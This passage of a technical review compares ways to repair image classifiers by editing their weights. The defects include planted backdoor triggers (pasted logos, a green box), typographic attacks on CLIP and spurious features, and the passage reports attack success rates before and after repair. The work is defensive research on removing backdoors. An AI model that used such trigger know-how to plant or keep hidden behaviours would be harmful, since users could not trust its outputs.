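L = I − D⁻¹S

and find the eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. These eigenvectors reveal the clusters. Take four pictures, where the heat maps of the first two highlight a tag and those of the last two highlight a horse. If the similarity is 1 within each pair and 0 between the pairs, L turns both (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) into zero. Reading off one entry from each vector gives (1, 0) for the tag pictures and (0, 1) for the horse pictures, so a long heat map has become two numbers that identify its cluster. Real clusters overlap, so the eigenvalues are small instead of zero and the points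 scatter.

In 2026, Delzer and Bender tested whether these clusters can supply the group labels that many repairs need. The last column shows how many of the pictures SpRAy assigned to each rare group belonged there.

| Dataset and spurious feature | True size of rare groups | Pictures assigned | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness | 10 and 10 | 10 and 11 | 100% and 82% |
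| Smiling, boldness of a watermark | 10 and 10 | 30 and 12 | 20% and 58% |
| Camelyon17, colour cast | 10 and 10 | none and 11 | – and 73% |
| Follicles, size | 125 and 114 | 92 and 145 | 76% and 63% |
| Hair colour, gender | 10 and 10 | no usable labels | – |

The labels were nearly perfect for background brightness and useless for gender, which a network recognises from many smaller clues such as beards and make-up. Only six of the 30 pictures assigned to one watermark group belonged there (20%), but those six were most of the ten that the group contained. A person checking all 30 by eye would have found them quickly, but an automatic repair would have to use labels that are mostly wrong.

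These results also needed a lot of human help. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so Delzer and Bender plotted the points in two dimensions and outlined the clusters by hand. The choice of layer mattered most. For Squares, heat maps from a middle layer worked better than those from the second-to-last layer, while the other datasets usually needed one of the deepest layers. The heat maps for the celebrity portraits were easy to interpret but clustered badly, while the poorer ones for Squares clustered well, so clarity didn't predict success. The team knew what they were looking for when they tuned these steps, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge could get the same results.

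Sometimes SpRAy found a different pattern. On Camelyon17, it grouped a few tissue images with a black bar across them, and on the hair-colour portraits it grouped people by background colour. Delzer and Bender count these as failures because they were looking for the colour cast and gender. But the black bar appeared only in images of one class, so it may have been a real defect that nobody had planned. Their test measures how well SpRAy recovers a known feature, so it probably understates how useful SpRAy is for discovering unknown ones.

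It is hard to tell how much bad labels harm a repair. On Follicles, RR-ClArC, the method that penalises sensitivity to a feature direction, reached an average group accuracy of 79.8% with true labels but 68.8% with SpRAy's, which is worse than the unrepaired network's 72.5%. On Squares, it scored seven points higher with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones, although the two sets were almost identical. This difference most likely comes from choosing between repaired networks using two validation pictures per rare group, and the same noise affects the other comparisons.

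### Scoring the layers

Once a picture shows the defect, the next step is to find the part of the network responsible. For deployment faults, Li and colleagues' agent compared each layer with a trustworthy record of how it should behave. No such record exists for a learned defect, so Yang and colleagues used a clean counterpart of the picture.

They look for the layer where a small edit would most quickly shrink the difference between the network's outputs for the corrupted picture x̃ and the clean picture x. Their estimate uses integrated gradients, a method that credits each unit with part of a change in the output:

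M_i = (a_i(x) − a_i(x̃)) × average of ∂f/∂a_i between x̃ and x

Here a_i is the activation of unit i, f is the output, and the average runs over pictures that blend gradually from corrupted to clean. Suppose only two units in a layer change. One falls from 4 to 0 and has an average gradient of −1, so its share is 4. The other rises from 1 to 2 with an average gradient of 0.5, so its share is 0.5. Together they account for a change of 4.5 in the output.

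Yang and colleagues argue that layers can be compared because each layer's shares add up to the same total, f(x) − f(x̃). Without this property, a layer could score highly just because its activations are large. However, the sum is exact only if activations change at a steady rate along the path and the whole signal passes through the layer. The second condition may not hold in the ResNets they tested, which have shortcuts that carry activations around layers.

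The final score also isn't the sum. It combines the list of shares M with C⁻¹k*, the direction along which a rank-one edit changes the layer's response:

score = ‖M (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ‖

For two vectors, this is the length of M multiplied by the length of C⁻¹k*. Doubling a layer's inputs and halving its weights would leave the network's output unchanged, but it would halve the length of C⁻¹k* and therefore the score. This may not matter much in practice, because normalisation layers keep activations on similar scales, but the score has to be justified by experiments.

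When Yang and colleagues edited eight layers of a ResNet-18 one at a time, the best layer to edit differed between datasets (CIFAR-10 and ImageNet) and between defects (backdoors and spurious features). *Encoded but Unused* (2026) reports that in models that answer questions about pictures, the layer at which the visual evidence for an answer becomes readable also varies across models and concepts. A fixed rule such as "edit the last layer" will therefore sometimes pick the wrong layer.

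To check the score, Yang and colleagues edited every candidate layer in 12 networks and compared the results with those for the layer the score ranked first. That layer was the best one to edit in nine networks: four of five ResNet-18s, four of five ResNet-34s and one of two EfficientNets. Random guessing among the 8, 16 or 12 candidate layers, respectively, would be right for about one network. But they don't report how often a fixed choice, such as the last layer, would have been best.

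The next table shows how much choosing the layer helped. The repairs used one pair of pictures for the backdoors and ten for the other two defects.

| Defect and measure | Before repair | Last layer edited | Layer chosen by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second logo, CIFAR-10: attack success | 99.8% | 4.5% | 0.7% |
| Second logo, ImageNet: attack success | 78.2% | 15.2% | 6.2% |
| Skin lesions: accuracy gap | 26.0 points | 4.5 points | 1.5 points |
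| Waterbirds: worst-group accuracy | 62.9% | 66.8% | 69.2% |

Choosing the layer helped in all four cases. It also roughly halved the remaining attack success rate with the first logo and helped in three other tests that Yang and colleagues report, so the gains are unlikely to be luck. But editing the last layer already achieved most of the improvement on every defect. Choosing a layer anew in each round also lets the method spread its edits over several layers, so some of the gain may come from spreading the edits rather than from finding the right place. A version that picked a random layer in each round would separate the two explanations.

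### Learning which weights to edit

*Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* (2024) looked for a much smaller target, a set of weights chosen separately for each misclassified picture. To narrow the search, the team first took 100 photographs of volleyballs that a 12-layer transformer had classified as basketballs, and fine-tuned three neighbouring layers at a time. In each layer they tried the attention part, where patches of the picture exchange information, and the feed-forward part, which processes each patch separately. Changing attention spoiled too many unrelated predictions. Changing the feed-forward parts of layers 8 to 10 gave the best compromise between correcting the errors and preserving other predictions, so the team made all later edits there.

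A second network, called a hypernetwork, then learned to choose weights within those layers. Its output is a mask m, with 1 for each group of weights to edit and 0 for the rest. Training it on real errors would have required many labelled mistakes, so the team made artificial ones by pasting a patch from one photograph onto another. The target was the transformer's own prediction for the photograph before the patch, so no labels were necessary. Each training step has two parts:

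1. The hypernetwork proposes a mask, and a few steps of gradient descent change only the selected weights so that the prediction moves back towards the target.
2. The hypernetwork adjusts its own weights to lower (remaining error) + λ × (number of selected weights).

The second term favours small masks, which should limit harm to the model's other predictions. For a real error, the hypernetwork uses the picture to produce a mask that selects weights, and ordinary fine-tuning on that one picture and its correct label changes those weights.

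The team tested this on 2,354 natural photographs in 16 groups of similar errors, along with 860 generated oil paintings and 1,092 generated scenes under stage lighting. To check for new errors, they used 2,071 pictures that the transformer classified correctly by a narrow margin, since an edit is most likely to change these results. Nearly every method could correct the picture it was given. The learned masks offered the best trade-off between correcting other pictures in the same group and keeping the narrow-margin pictures correct, ahead of two methods that choose weights by gradient-based attribution.

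A control experiment, in which the team replaced the learned masks with random ones of the same size, matters more than the ranking. The random masks were clearly worse only when the edit covered less than 1.65% of the network's weights. With larger edits, the choice of weights hardly mattered, presumably because the coarse search had already found suitable layers and any reasonable sample of weights within them would do. Knowing the exact location is therefore useful mainly for very small edits.

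The masks seem to reflect the type of error. At the smallest size, masks for pictures with the same kind of error overlapped much more than masks for pictures with different kinds. Averaging the masks from two or three pictures with the same kind of error also improved the repair.

### Units or directions

Several methods try to locate a defect in single units, which works for some networks but not others. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) compared three networks on Waterbirds. They measured how strongly each unit in the last feature layer responded to bird pixels and to background pixels, then trained a new linear classifier using only the units most focused on the bird.

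Dropping the background units helped in ResNet-50 and RegNetY, both convolutional networks. It didn't help in DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, where keeping only the bird units made the results worse. DINOv2's units differed less in what they responded to, and Darbinyan and colleagues conclude that most were neither purely useful nor purely spurious.

A mixture like this can still separate cleanly along other directions. Suppose one unit outputs b + g and another b − g, where b is the evidence for the bird and g the evidence for the background. Removing either unit leaves both kinds of evidence in the other, but adding the two gives 2b, which contains no background evidence. Darbinyan and colleagues trained a linear transformation to find such combinations, using labels for both the bird and the background. The table shows the results for ResNet-50.

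| Features given to the classifier | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 2,048 units | 60.2% |
| The 100 units most focused on the bird | 67.7% |
| The 300 most focused after a random rotation | 55.8% |
| Bird part of the learned transformation | 78.7% |
| The 20 main directions within that part | 81.7% |
| All units, but trained with balanced backgrounds | 82.9% |

The random rotation mixes the units together without losing information. Selection worked worse after the rotation, so ResNet-50's units have some individual meaning. But well-chosen directions were 14 points better than well-chosen units and nearly matched training on balanced data. The learned transformation also beat unit selection for DINOv2. So a repairer who can estimate a direction should usually prefer using it to switching off units, particularly in newer transformers. However, labelling the bird and the background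 in every training picture takes considerable work.

Hashemifar and colleagues also consider single units too narrow, because a fault in one affects everything it feeds. They rank pathways of connected units instead. They judged these rankings by how well they helped generate new images on which the model fails, so it is unclear whether pathways are better places to make repairs than single units.

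### When the located place isn't the best place to edit

The most direct challenge to locating defects before editing comes from research on language models. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) studied GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, and 652 facts that it reproduced correctly, such as which country a city is in.

They located each fact by causal tracing, which adds noise to the name of the city so that the model stops giving the right answer, then restores the original activations at a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that this restores. If the noise lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.92 to almost zero and restoring some layers raises it to 0.46, those layers have an effect of about 0.5. Yang and colleagues use a similar procedure, which also compares a corrupted input with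 a clean one.

Hase and colleagues then replaced each fact with a false one, using a rank-one edit at nine different layers. If location mattered, edits should have worked best at layers with a large tracing effect. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual place to edit, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

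The first of these percentages is easy to misread because average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Much of the variation therefore probably comes from that one layer, where the edit works badly. Tracing could hardly predict the best layer when nearly all of them worked well. Either way, locating a fact doesn't help a repairer in practice if an edit works almost anywhere.

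Hase and colleagues also tried erasing and strengthening facts, which seem more likely to depend on where the fact sits. The tracing effect still explained at most 3.2% more of the variation. It helped most when the edit had to restore the right answer to the same noisy input that tracing uses, but even then, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing. They suggest that many layers could store a fact, though only some happen to, and that information builds up gradually from layer to layer, so an edit in one layer can override what others have added.

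A successful edit is also weak evidence that it hit the right place. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied a method for making a language model more truthful. The method picks the 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads (units that move information between words) whose activations best separate true answers from false ones. It then shifts those activations by a fixed formula. With this formula, editing the chosen heads worked far better than editing random ones, which looks like good evidence that truthfulness is located there.

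Wang and Veitch then used gradient descent to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. The chosen heads lost their advantage, which had arisen because the formula suited them better. Random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to the results of fine-tuning across all the attention layers. Of 24 heads tried one at a time, five were enough on their own, and none of the five had looked important in the original test.

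### Do these findings apply to image models?

Some results on image models also suggest that a repair need not be made where the defect arises. Random masks worked about as well as learned ones until the edit became very small. Editing the last layer removed most of every backdoor that Yang and colleagues tested. Kirichenko and colleagues repaired many classifiers by refitting only the final layer, even though earlier layers produce the background features. ResNets and vision transformers also have residual connections, which let information build up from layer to layer, so later layers may well override earlier ones here too.

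However, there are good reasons not to apply the language results directly to image models. Hase and colleagues studied short factual sentences in two models and warn that other kinds of knowledge may behave differently. More importantly, causal tracing measures where information is, while the layer score estimates what an edit would do. Almost by definition, the layer score should be a better guide to editing, and it was in nine of 12 networks. The language results are therefore stronger evidence against choosing a layer because the defect seems to be stored there than against choosing one because a small trial change there has a large effect.

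Wang and Veitch's warning applies more directly because Yang and colleagues used one learning rate for every layer on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A layer could look like the best place to edit because that rate happened to suit it. Tuning the edit separately for each layer might have reduced the differences between layers.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

Testing whether locating a defect helps repair it requires changing only where the edit is made. A team would take one defective network and one set of example pairs, and apply the same kind of edit at the located layer, at several randomly chosen layers and at the final layer. Following Wang and Veitch, they would tune the edit separately at each layer. They would also stop each edit at the same loss of overall accuracy, since otherwise one layer could do better just because it allowed a stronger edit. They would then compare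 how well the repairs work on new images, using a measure such as attack success rate or worst-group accuracy.

Editing each layer separately as well would show how much choosing the best layer could gain. Yang and colleagues already did this for their 12 networks but reported only how often the score found the best layer. Finding that layer is hardly worth the effort if editing it leaves an attack success rate of 1% and editing an average layer leaves 2%, but it is essential if editing an average layer leaves 30%.

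The test should include edits of different sizes, because the mask experiment suggests that location matters more as edits shrink. It should also cover several kinds of defect, because a logo that always looks the same may enter the network at a recognisable layer, while a confusion between two similar classes may have no particular location.

If editing the located layer works clearly better than editing random layers, locating the defect is useful. If the two work equally well but both work better than editing the final layer, repairers should edit an inner layer, and it doesn't matter much which one. If all three work equally well, the final layer is the sensible choice, because it needs no search and its effect on the class scores is easy to calculate.

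## How the strength of an edit costs overall performance

A stronger edit usually removes more of the defect but also spoils more correct behaviour, wherever in the network it is made. A formula gives the exact disturbance that a rank-one edit causes inside a linear layer. It helps explain why some defects can be repaired with little damage to correct behaviour and others cannot.

### The price of a rank-one edit

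Suppose a repair has to change a layer's output for the key k by an amount r. The edit adds a matrix Δ to the weights, so it needs Δk = r. But it also shifts the output for every stored key kᵢ by Δkᵢ. The total squared disturbance is

D = Σ |Δkᵢ|²

The edit that makes D as small as possible is the least-squares edit:

Δ = r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

As before, C is KKᵀ, which records how strongly input features occur together in ordinary images. This edit shifts the output for kᵢ by r times (kᵀC⁻¹kᵢ) / (kᵀC⁻¹k). The squares of the numerators add up to kᵀC⁻¹CC⁻¹k, which is just kᵀC⁻¹k. One factor cancels, leaving

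D = |r|² / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

No other edit to this layer can make the full change and disturb the stored outputs less than this one. Applying it at a fraction α of full strength causes α² times as much disturbance and leaves a fraction 1 − α of the error in the output for k.

As an example, suppose a layer has two input features, with C = diag(100, 1) and |r| = 1. Ordinary images then use the first feature heavily and the second rarely.

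| Key | Full edit | Half-strength edit |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), the rarely used direction | 1 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0), the heavily used direction | 100 | 25 |
| (1, 1), both features together | 0.99 | 0.25 |

The last row shows that a defect can be repaired with little loss of overall performance, even in an otherwise ordinary picture, as long as the defect has one distinctive feature for the edit to act on. A pasted logo probably has such a feature, while a watery background shares its features with many ordinary pictures.

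Because the cost grows with the square of α, the first tenth of an edit causes 1% of the disturbance and the last tenth causes 19%. Stopping early is therefore attractive if weakening the defect is enough to let the right class win. How early depends on the price. If a repairer minimises α²D + μ(1 − α)², where μ is the weight on the remaining error, the best strength is

α = μ / (μ + D)

With μ = 10, that means 91% of the full edit when D is 1, but only 9% when D is 100.

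### Why disturbance is only a proxy for accuracy

A shift in a layer's output changes a prediction only if it alters the class scores enough for another class to overtake the top one. Suppose one edit shifts the outputs for a hundred pictures by 1 each, and another shifts the output for a single picture by 10. The squared shifts add up to 100 in both cases. If changing a prediction takes a shift of 2, the first edit causes no errors and the second causes one. If it takes only 0.5, the first edit causes a hundred errors and the second still causes one.

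So accuracy needn't fall in proportion to α². It may stay flat until the shifts are large enough to change the model's closest decisions, then drop quickly. Later layers can also suppress or amplify a shift. And C gives a key from a patch of sky the same weight as a key from an animal's face, though the face probably matters more to the prediction.

The direction of an edit can affect overall accuracy more than how much of the defect it removes. Yang and colleagues tested this on pictures of handwritten digits with an empty block above or below the digit. The network relied partly on the block to classify the picture. A one-pair edit cut their measure of this reliance from 3.60 to 2.42 and lowered accuracy from 99.17% to 99.03%. Regularisation based on integrated gradients cut the measure only to 3.42 and lowered accuracy to 94.14%.

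### Choosing the strength

Since the formula can't predict lost accuracy, repairers usually measure it as they go. The repair loop of Yang and colleagues limits how much accuracy the network can lose. After each round of editing, it measures the accuracy lost so far and the gap between the network's outputs for the corrupted and clean pictures. The loop stops when the gap is small enough. If a round exceeds the accuracy limit, the loop discards it and returns the previous network. The limit was 3% for backdoors, 5% for skin lesions and 7% for planted spurious features.

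A budget limits how much accuracy a repair can lose, but it doesn't make the repair efficient. Under the same budgets as rewriting, fine-tuning on one example lowered accuracy by about 3 points on each backdoor and most attacks still succeeded, so it probably reached the limit before it could disable the backdoors. Rewriting from one pair disabled the CIFAR-10 backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy.

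A trade-off curve shows such differences better than a single result. Yang and colleagues plotted the drop in the network's false confidence in the attacker's class against the loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, their edit gave a better trade-off than fine-tuning throughout the comparison they describe, and it reduced accuracy only marginally.

Exposure minimisation, the method that turns down features the available pictures don't use, has no such gap to measure because those pictures never show the defect. Its strength depends on λ, but the same λ has different effects in different layers, since activations vary in size. Linhardt and colleagues therefore set a target for the average scaling factor in each layer and search for the λ that meets it. For layer l of L, the target is

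t_l = 1 − (1 − p)(l − 1) / (L − 1)

With five layers and p = 0.6, the targets are 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The repairer now has only p to choose, and takes the strongest setting that keeps validation accuracy within a chosen allowance, or slack, of the original. With no slack, this rule tends to result in almost no repair.

On most of Linhardt and colleagues' datasets, more slack narrowed the gap between accuracy with and without the artefact, or kept it small, up to a point. Beyond that, both accuracies fell because the method had started to remove useful features. The usual 5% was too much for the digits with corner pixels and for telling cartons from envelopes. Fine-tuning outperformed their method on the carton task, which they attribute to the choice of strength rather than the method itself. They suggest a slack of 1% to 5%, with lower values for small samples, because a small sample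 leaves more units inactive and the method may then suppress useful ones.

Interpolation offers control after a repair is finished. The repairer keeps the original weights W and the repaired weights W′, then uses

W_α = (1 − α)W + αW′

For one linear layer, this is the same as an edit at strength α, so the α² rule applies. In the toy horse classifier, α = 0.7 lowers the tag's weight from 2 to 0.6, which is the moderate edit that classified both pictures correctly. Trying another α requires a test run but no training, so a single repair can produce a trade-off curve.

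Interpolation is less predictable when a repair changes several layers. Suppose two layers each multiply their input by 1, and a repair changes the factors to 3 and 1/3. The original and repaired networks both leave the input unchanged, but the network halfway between them has factors of 2 and 2/3, so it multiplies the input by about 1.33. An interpolated network can therefore perform badly even when the original and repaired networks both perform well.

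### Conflicting results on P-ClArC

P-ClArC, which projects a feature direction out of a layer's activations, lowered accuracy in one study and raised it in another. Yang and colleagues put a logo on half the training pictures of one CIFAR-10 class, then applied the method using 20 cleaned pictures. Accuracy on pictures of that class without the logo fell from 94.4% to 16.9%, and overall accuracy fell from 94.0% to 88.3%. Delzer and Bender tested P-ClArC on nine test cases made from five datasets, and it raised average group accuracy in all nine, by 0.9 to 27.5 points.

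Average group accuracy can rise while ordinary accuracy falls, but on CIFAR-10 both must have fallen. The pictures form four groups, according to whether they belong to the affected class and whether they carry the logo. The two groups from the affected class lost 160 points between them. Pictures from the other classes without the logo were already at about 94%, so that group could gain at most about 6 points, and the group from the other classes with the logo could gain at most 100. The average over the four groups must therefore have fallen by at least 13 points.

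The measure does hide a loss of accuracy in Delzer and Bender's results, though. On the more strongly biased version of the Camelyon17 tissue images, P-ClArC raised average group accuracy from 55.3% to 72.1%, and the worst group ended at 62.6%. Given these figures, no two groups can average more than 81.6%. The original network had scored 99.0% on validation pictures that came almost entirely from the two common groups. The repair therefore probably lowered accuracy by at least 17 points on pictures with the same bias. On Squares, however, the common groups lost no accuracy.

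P-ClArC most likely avoided a collapse in the newer comparison because Delzer and Bender fine-tuned the layers after the projection. They kept the earlier layers frozen, since changing those could shift the spurious feature to a new direction. Yang and colleagues describe no fine-tuning after the projection. The number of examples is a less likely explanation, because most of Delzer and Bender's training sets had only eight images in each rare group.

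Their search over 13 possible positions for the projection probably helped too. On one version of the hair-colour data, projecting right after the first layer lowered average group accuracy even with fine-tuning. Neither study tested the effect of fine-tuning directly by running the method with and without it on the same network.

On CIFAR-10, the projection must have removed more than the logo. The network already handled pictures of that class without the logo, so removing only the logo shouldn't have required more training. If the ten classes are equally common in the test set, the other nine gained about two points of accuracy on average, which suggests that the network mostly stopped predicting the affected class. In the same experiment on ImageNet, overall accuracy fell by 2.2 points. One class out of 1,000 can account for at most 0.1 points of that, so there the projection also harmed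 other classes.

### Why suppression removes useful features

P-ClArC assumes that pictures without the artefact don't vary along its direction. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues tested this in *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) on a network that distinguishes two kinds of computer-generated bird. They planted a backdoor that made the network predict the second kind whenever a green box appeared. Ordinary pictures of the second kind also scored high along the green-box direction, because the network had partly merged the trigger with the class. P-ClArC's projection pushed those pictures towards the other class, and a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean pictures fell from 98.8% to 40.1%. The same may well have happened to the CIFAR-10 network.

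Similarly, the direction for bright reflections in their skin-lesion network also responded to pale skin and white patches, which may be relevant to a diagnosis.

Two artefacts that often appear together cause the same problem. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) added a timestamp to 40% of the portraits of blond people and 0.5% of the others. A white box appeared in half of the portraits with timestamps but only a tenth of those without, so the estimated timestamp direction also captured the box. Projecting out this direction helped slightly on pictures with timestamps but substantially lowered accuracy on clean ones.

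To fix this, that study adjusted the directions for all 42 labelled properties together, with a penalty whenever two of them weren't perpendicular. Projection with the adjusted timestamp direction performed well on both kinds of picture. However, a very strong penalty makes the directions worse at detecting their own properties. The method also needs labels for the overlapping properties, so it can't separate the defect from an unlabelled one.

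A finer edit can sometimes avoid the trade-off. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) splits the attention heads in CLIP into smaller components. Suppressing only the spurious components raised both overall and worst-group accuracy, and worked better than removing whole heads.

However, an edit may preserve accuracy because it does little. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) removed 40 of the 512 units in a late layer of a skin-cancer classifier, choosing units that responded to red skin, plasters and rulers. Accuracy on clean pictures rose slightly, but the network was still highly sensitive to the artefacts, and adding a red tint lowered accuracy on harmless lesions by more than 20%. Retraining on data without the artefacts reduced the sensitivity much more.

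### When a spurious feature helps

Another problem is that even a perfectly isolated spurious feature can be useful, as Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) point out in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*. For example, a flame isn't part of a matchstick, but when it is so bright that the matchstick is hard to see, the flame is good evidence that a matchstick is there.

A feature can also be spurious for one class and essential for another. In their study, a feature that seems to detect mountains was spurious for ibexes, marmots and skis but essential for valleys and volcanoes. Removing it from every picture might stop the network from seeing an ibex in an empty landscape, but could also stop the network from recognising a volcano.

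People in the study judged five highly predictive features for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and found that 630 of the 5,000 were spurious. In 15 classes, all five were spurious. Suppressing all five could leave a network with little information for recognizing those classes, unless it has other features for them.

This is an argument against removing every spurious feature, but not against reducing a network's reliance on them. Singla and colleagues added random noise outside the main object during training and penalized networks for sensitivity to those regions. Accuracy on images with corrupted surroundings rose by 12 points, and ordinary accuracy rose by 0.58 points. But they trained on more than a million pictures, and a small edit may not achieve the same.

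### Suppressing a feature only when it appears

Bareeva and colleagues keep the projection but apply it only to images that seem to need it. Their method, Reactive ClArC, first runs the network normally, then checks whether the predicted class is one the artefact is known to affect, whether a separate detector finds the artefact, or both. If the condition holds, the method projects out the direction and runs the later layers again. Otherwise, it keeps the original prediction.

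Suppose a network has learned to associate stripes with horses because of striped hurdles in the background of its training images. Removing the stripe direction from every image would make zebras harder to recognise. If the edit applies only when the network predicts "horse", it doesn't affect images of zebras that the network already recognises correctly.

The next table gives accuracies in per cent. "Always" means ordinary P-ClArC, and "conditional" means that both conditions must hold. The clean skin-lesion pictures have no artefacts, and every picture in the second test has an added reflection.

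| Network | Clean: before | Clean: always | Clean: conditional | Reflection: before | Reflection: always | Reflection: conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.0 | 50.1 | 45.1 | 50.3 |
| VGG-16 | 79.5 | 63.8 | 79.2 | 20.1 | 56.8 | 27.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 | 51.5 | 84.4 | 57.9 | 51.7 | 63.0 |

The condition prevented nearly all the damage to clean pictures, as expected. If suppression lowers performance by 22 points when it applies to every clean picture, the drop should be about one point when it applies to 5% of them, as long as those pictures are typical.

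But the condition also prevented much of the repair. With VGG-16, unconditional projection raised accuracy on pictures with reflections by almost 37 points, while the conditional version raised it by only 7. The detector missed some reflections, so the network processed those pictures without the projection. A condition on the predicted class alone repaired more, raising accuracy on pictures with reflections to 59.5%, 47.7% and 65.7% on the three networks. It lowered accuracy on clean pictures only slightly for the first two, but by 6.7 points for EfficientNet-B0.

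The advantage of conditional projection on clean pictures grows with the number of artefacts suppressed. When Bareeva and colleagues suppressed ten background objects at once in another bird network, a ResNet-18, unconditional projection cut accuracy on clean pictures from 93.3% to 3.6%, while conditional projection kept it at 93.3%.

A condition can't improve the projection itself. In VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, projection failed to restore accuracy on pictures containing the green-box backdoor trigger, whatever the condition. Even when the condition correctly detects an artefact, the projection may remove useful features from that picture.

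*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) applies the same idea to written words that mislead CLIP, suppressing the attention heads that respond to them. The conditional version records how active each head normally is on clean pictures, then suppresses a head only when its activity is unusually high. On the largest network named in the results, ViT-bigG/14, this cut the loss of clean accuracy from 2.9 points to 0.4. Across ten configurations, the loss was close to zero, and the method kept most of the accuracy that constant suppression recovered on pictures with misleading text.

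The extra computation is only one matrix-vector product and one length calculation per selected head. Recording normal activity requires no labels, but setting the threshold for "unusually high" requires examples of the attack. For each network, the study tried seven thresholds, kept the one with the highest accuracy on attacked pictures, and then tested it on others.

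## How few-example repair compares with repair from larger datasets

A repair method may edit a network using a single pair of images but still need thousands of others to compute statistics, check accuracy or choose settings. A fair comparison with repair from larger datasets has to count those images too. On present evidence, editing with one pair can work better than ordinary fine-tuning on 20 examples when the defect is a logo that always looks the same. When the spurious feature varies from image to image, methods that use more images, or can generate them, usually do better.

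### Five repairs of the same networks

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender applied five repairs to the same defective networks, which removes many of the differences that make separate studies hard to compare. The networks were two-class ResNet-18 classifiers trained from random weights on data with one spurious feature. For four of the five datasets, they drew 800 training images and 200 validation images, in two versions. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature matched the class in 98% of images, which left two rare groups with eight training images and two validation images each. In the asymmetric version, only one class was biased, which left one rare group of that size. The fifth dataset, Follicles, kept its natural bias and had 93 training images in its smallest group.

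DFR and Group DRO balance the groups, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC suppress a feature direction, and CFKD generates the missing images. Every method except CFKD received correct group labels, while CFKD used a teacher network to evaluate the images it generated. The table gives average group accuracy on test images as a percentage.

| Test case | Unrepaired | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
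|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Hair colour, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Hair colour, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
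| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Average gain | – | 19.4 | 14.3 | 10.6 | 6.6 | 4.2 |

CFKD came first in six of the nine cases and second in two. Its lead on Follicles is too small to mean much, since that dataset has only about 150 test images. On worst-group accuracy, CFKD led in only four cases and RR-ClArC led in three. On the symmetric Camelyon17 tissue images, for example, CFKD's worst-group accuracy was 45.9% and RR-ClArC's was 68.7%.

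Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy on the common groups falls. On symmetric Squares, Group DRO classified about half the images in each rare group correctly, compared with almost none for the unrepaired network. But its average accuracy was only 61.3%, so accuracy on the two common groups must have fallen from nearly 100% to about 72%.

The ranking reversed on asymmetric Camelyon17. DFR came first, with P-ClArC and Group DRO less than a point behind. RR-ClArC and CFKD brought no improvement, and CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender looked through the generated tissue images and found nothing obviously wrong, but judging whether a changed pattern of cells is realistic takes a pathologist, so they could not explain the failure or tell which settings to change.

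The comparison is also less independent than it looks. Its figures for CFKD and Group DRO match to the decimal those Bender and colleagues published in October 2025 on all five cases the two studies share, so they probably come from the same runs. The DFR figures differ by 4 to 9 points on four of the five cases. How someone runs DFR evidently matters at least as much as the choice between DFR and Group DRO, whose average gains differ by 2.4 points.

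The comparison may understate CFKD's performance, because CFKD ran with mostly default settings while P-ClArC and RR-ClArC had extensive searches. A full search for CFKD would have taken too long. CFKD was still the slowest method to run. P-ClArC's final fine-tuning typically took a minute or two, and Group DRO never took more than two hours.

### Why refitting on 32 images did so little

DFR used 32 images for every dataset except Follicles, where it used 372. It gained 1 point on symmetric Squares and 10.2 points on Follicles, but these two results don't isolate the effect of sample size, because Follicles also has a weaker bias and a different kind of spurious feature. Even with the same 32 images, DFR's effect ranged from a loss of 1.2 points on asymmetric Smiling to a gain of 7.9 on symmetric Camelyon17.

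A better explanation is that the network had little left to learn from most of the 32 images. Delzer and Bender took them from the network's training data, and in most cases the network already classified all of them correctly. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct class's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the network gives that class. At p = 0.6 the gradient is −0.4, but at p = 0.99 it is only −0.01, so gradient descent barely changes the weights. On Follicles, the network had classified only 81.6% of the refitting images correctly, so it had more to learn from them.

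Held-out images would have avoided much of this problem, and Kirichenko and colleagues had found that they work significantly better. Delzer and Bender knew this but withheld such images so that every method would start from the same network and the same data. They warn that this decision probably made DFR less effective. They also continued training the existing final layer, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new one. A new layer would at least have started with errors to correct, although the features it relied on had already adapted to those 32 images.

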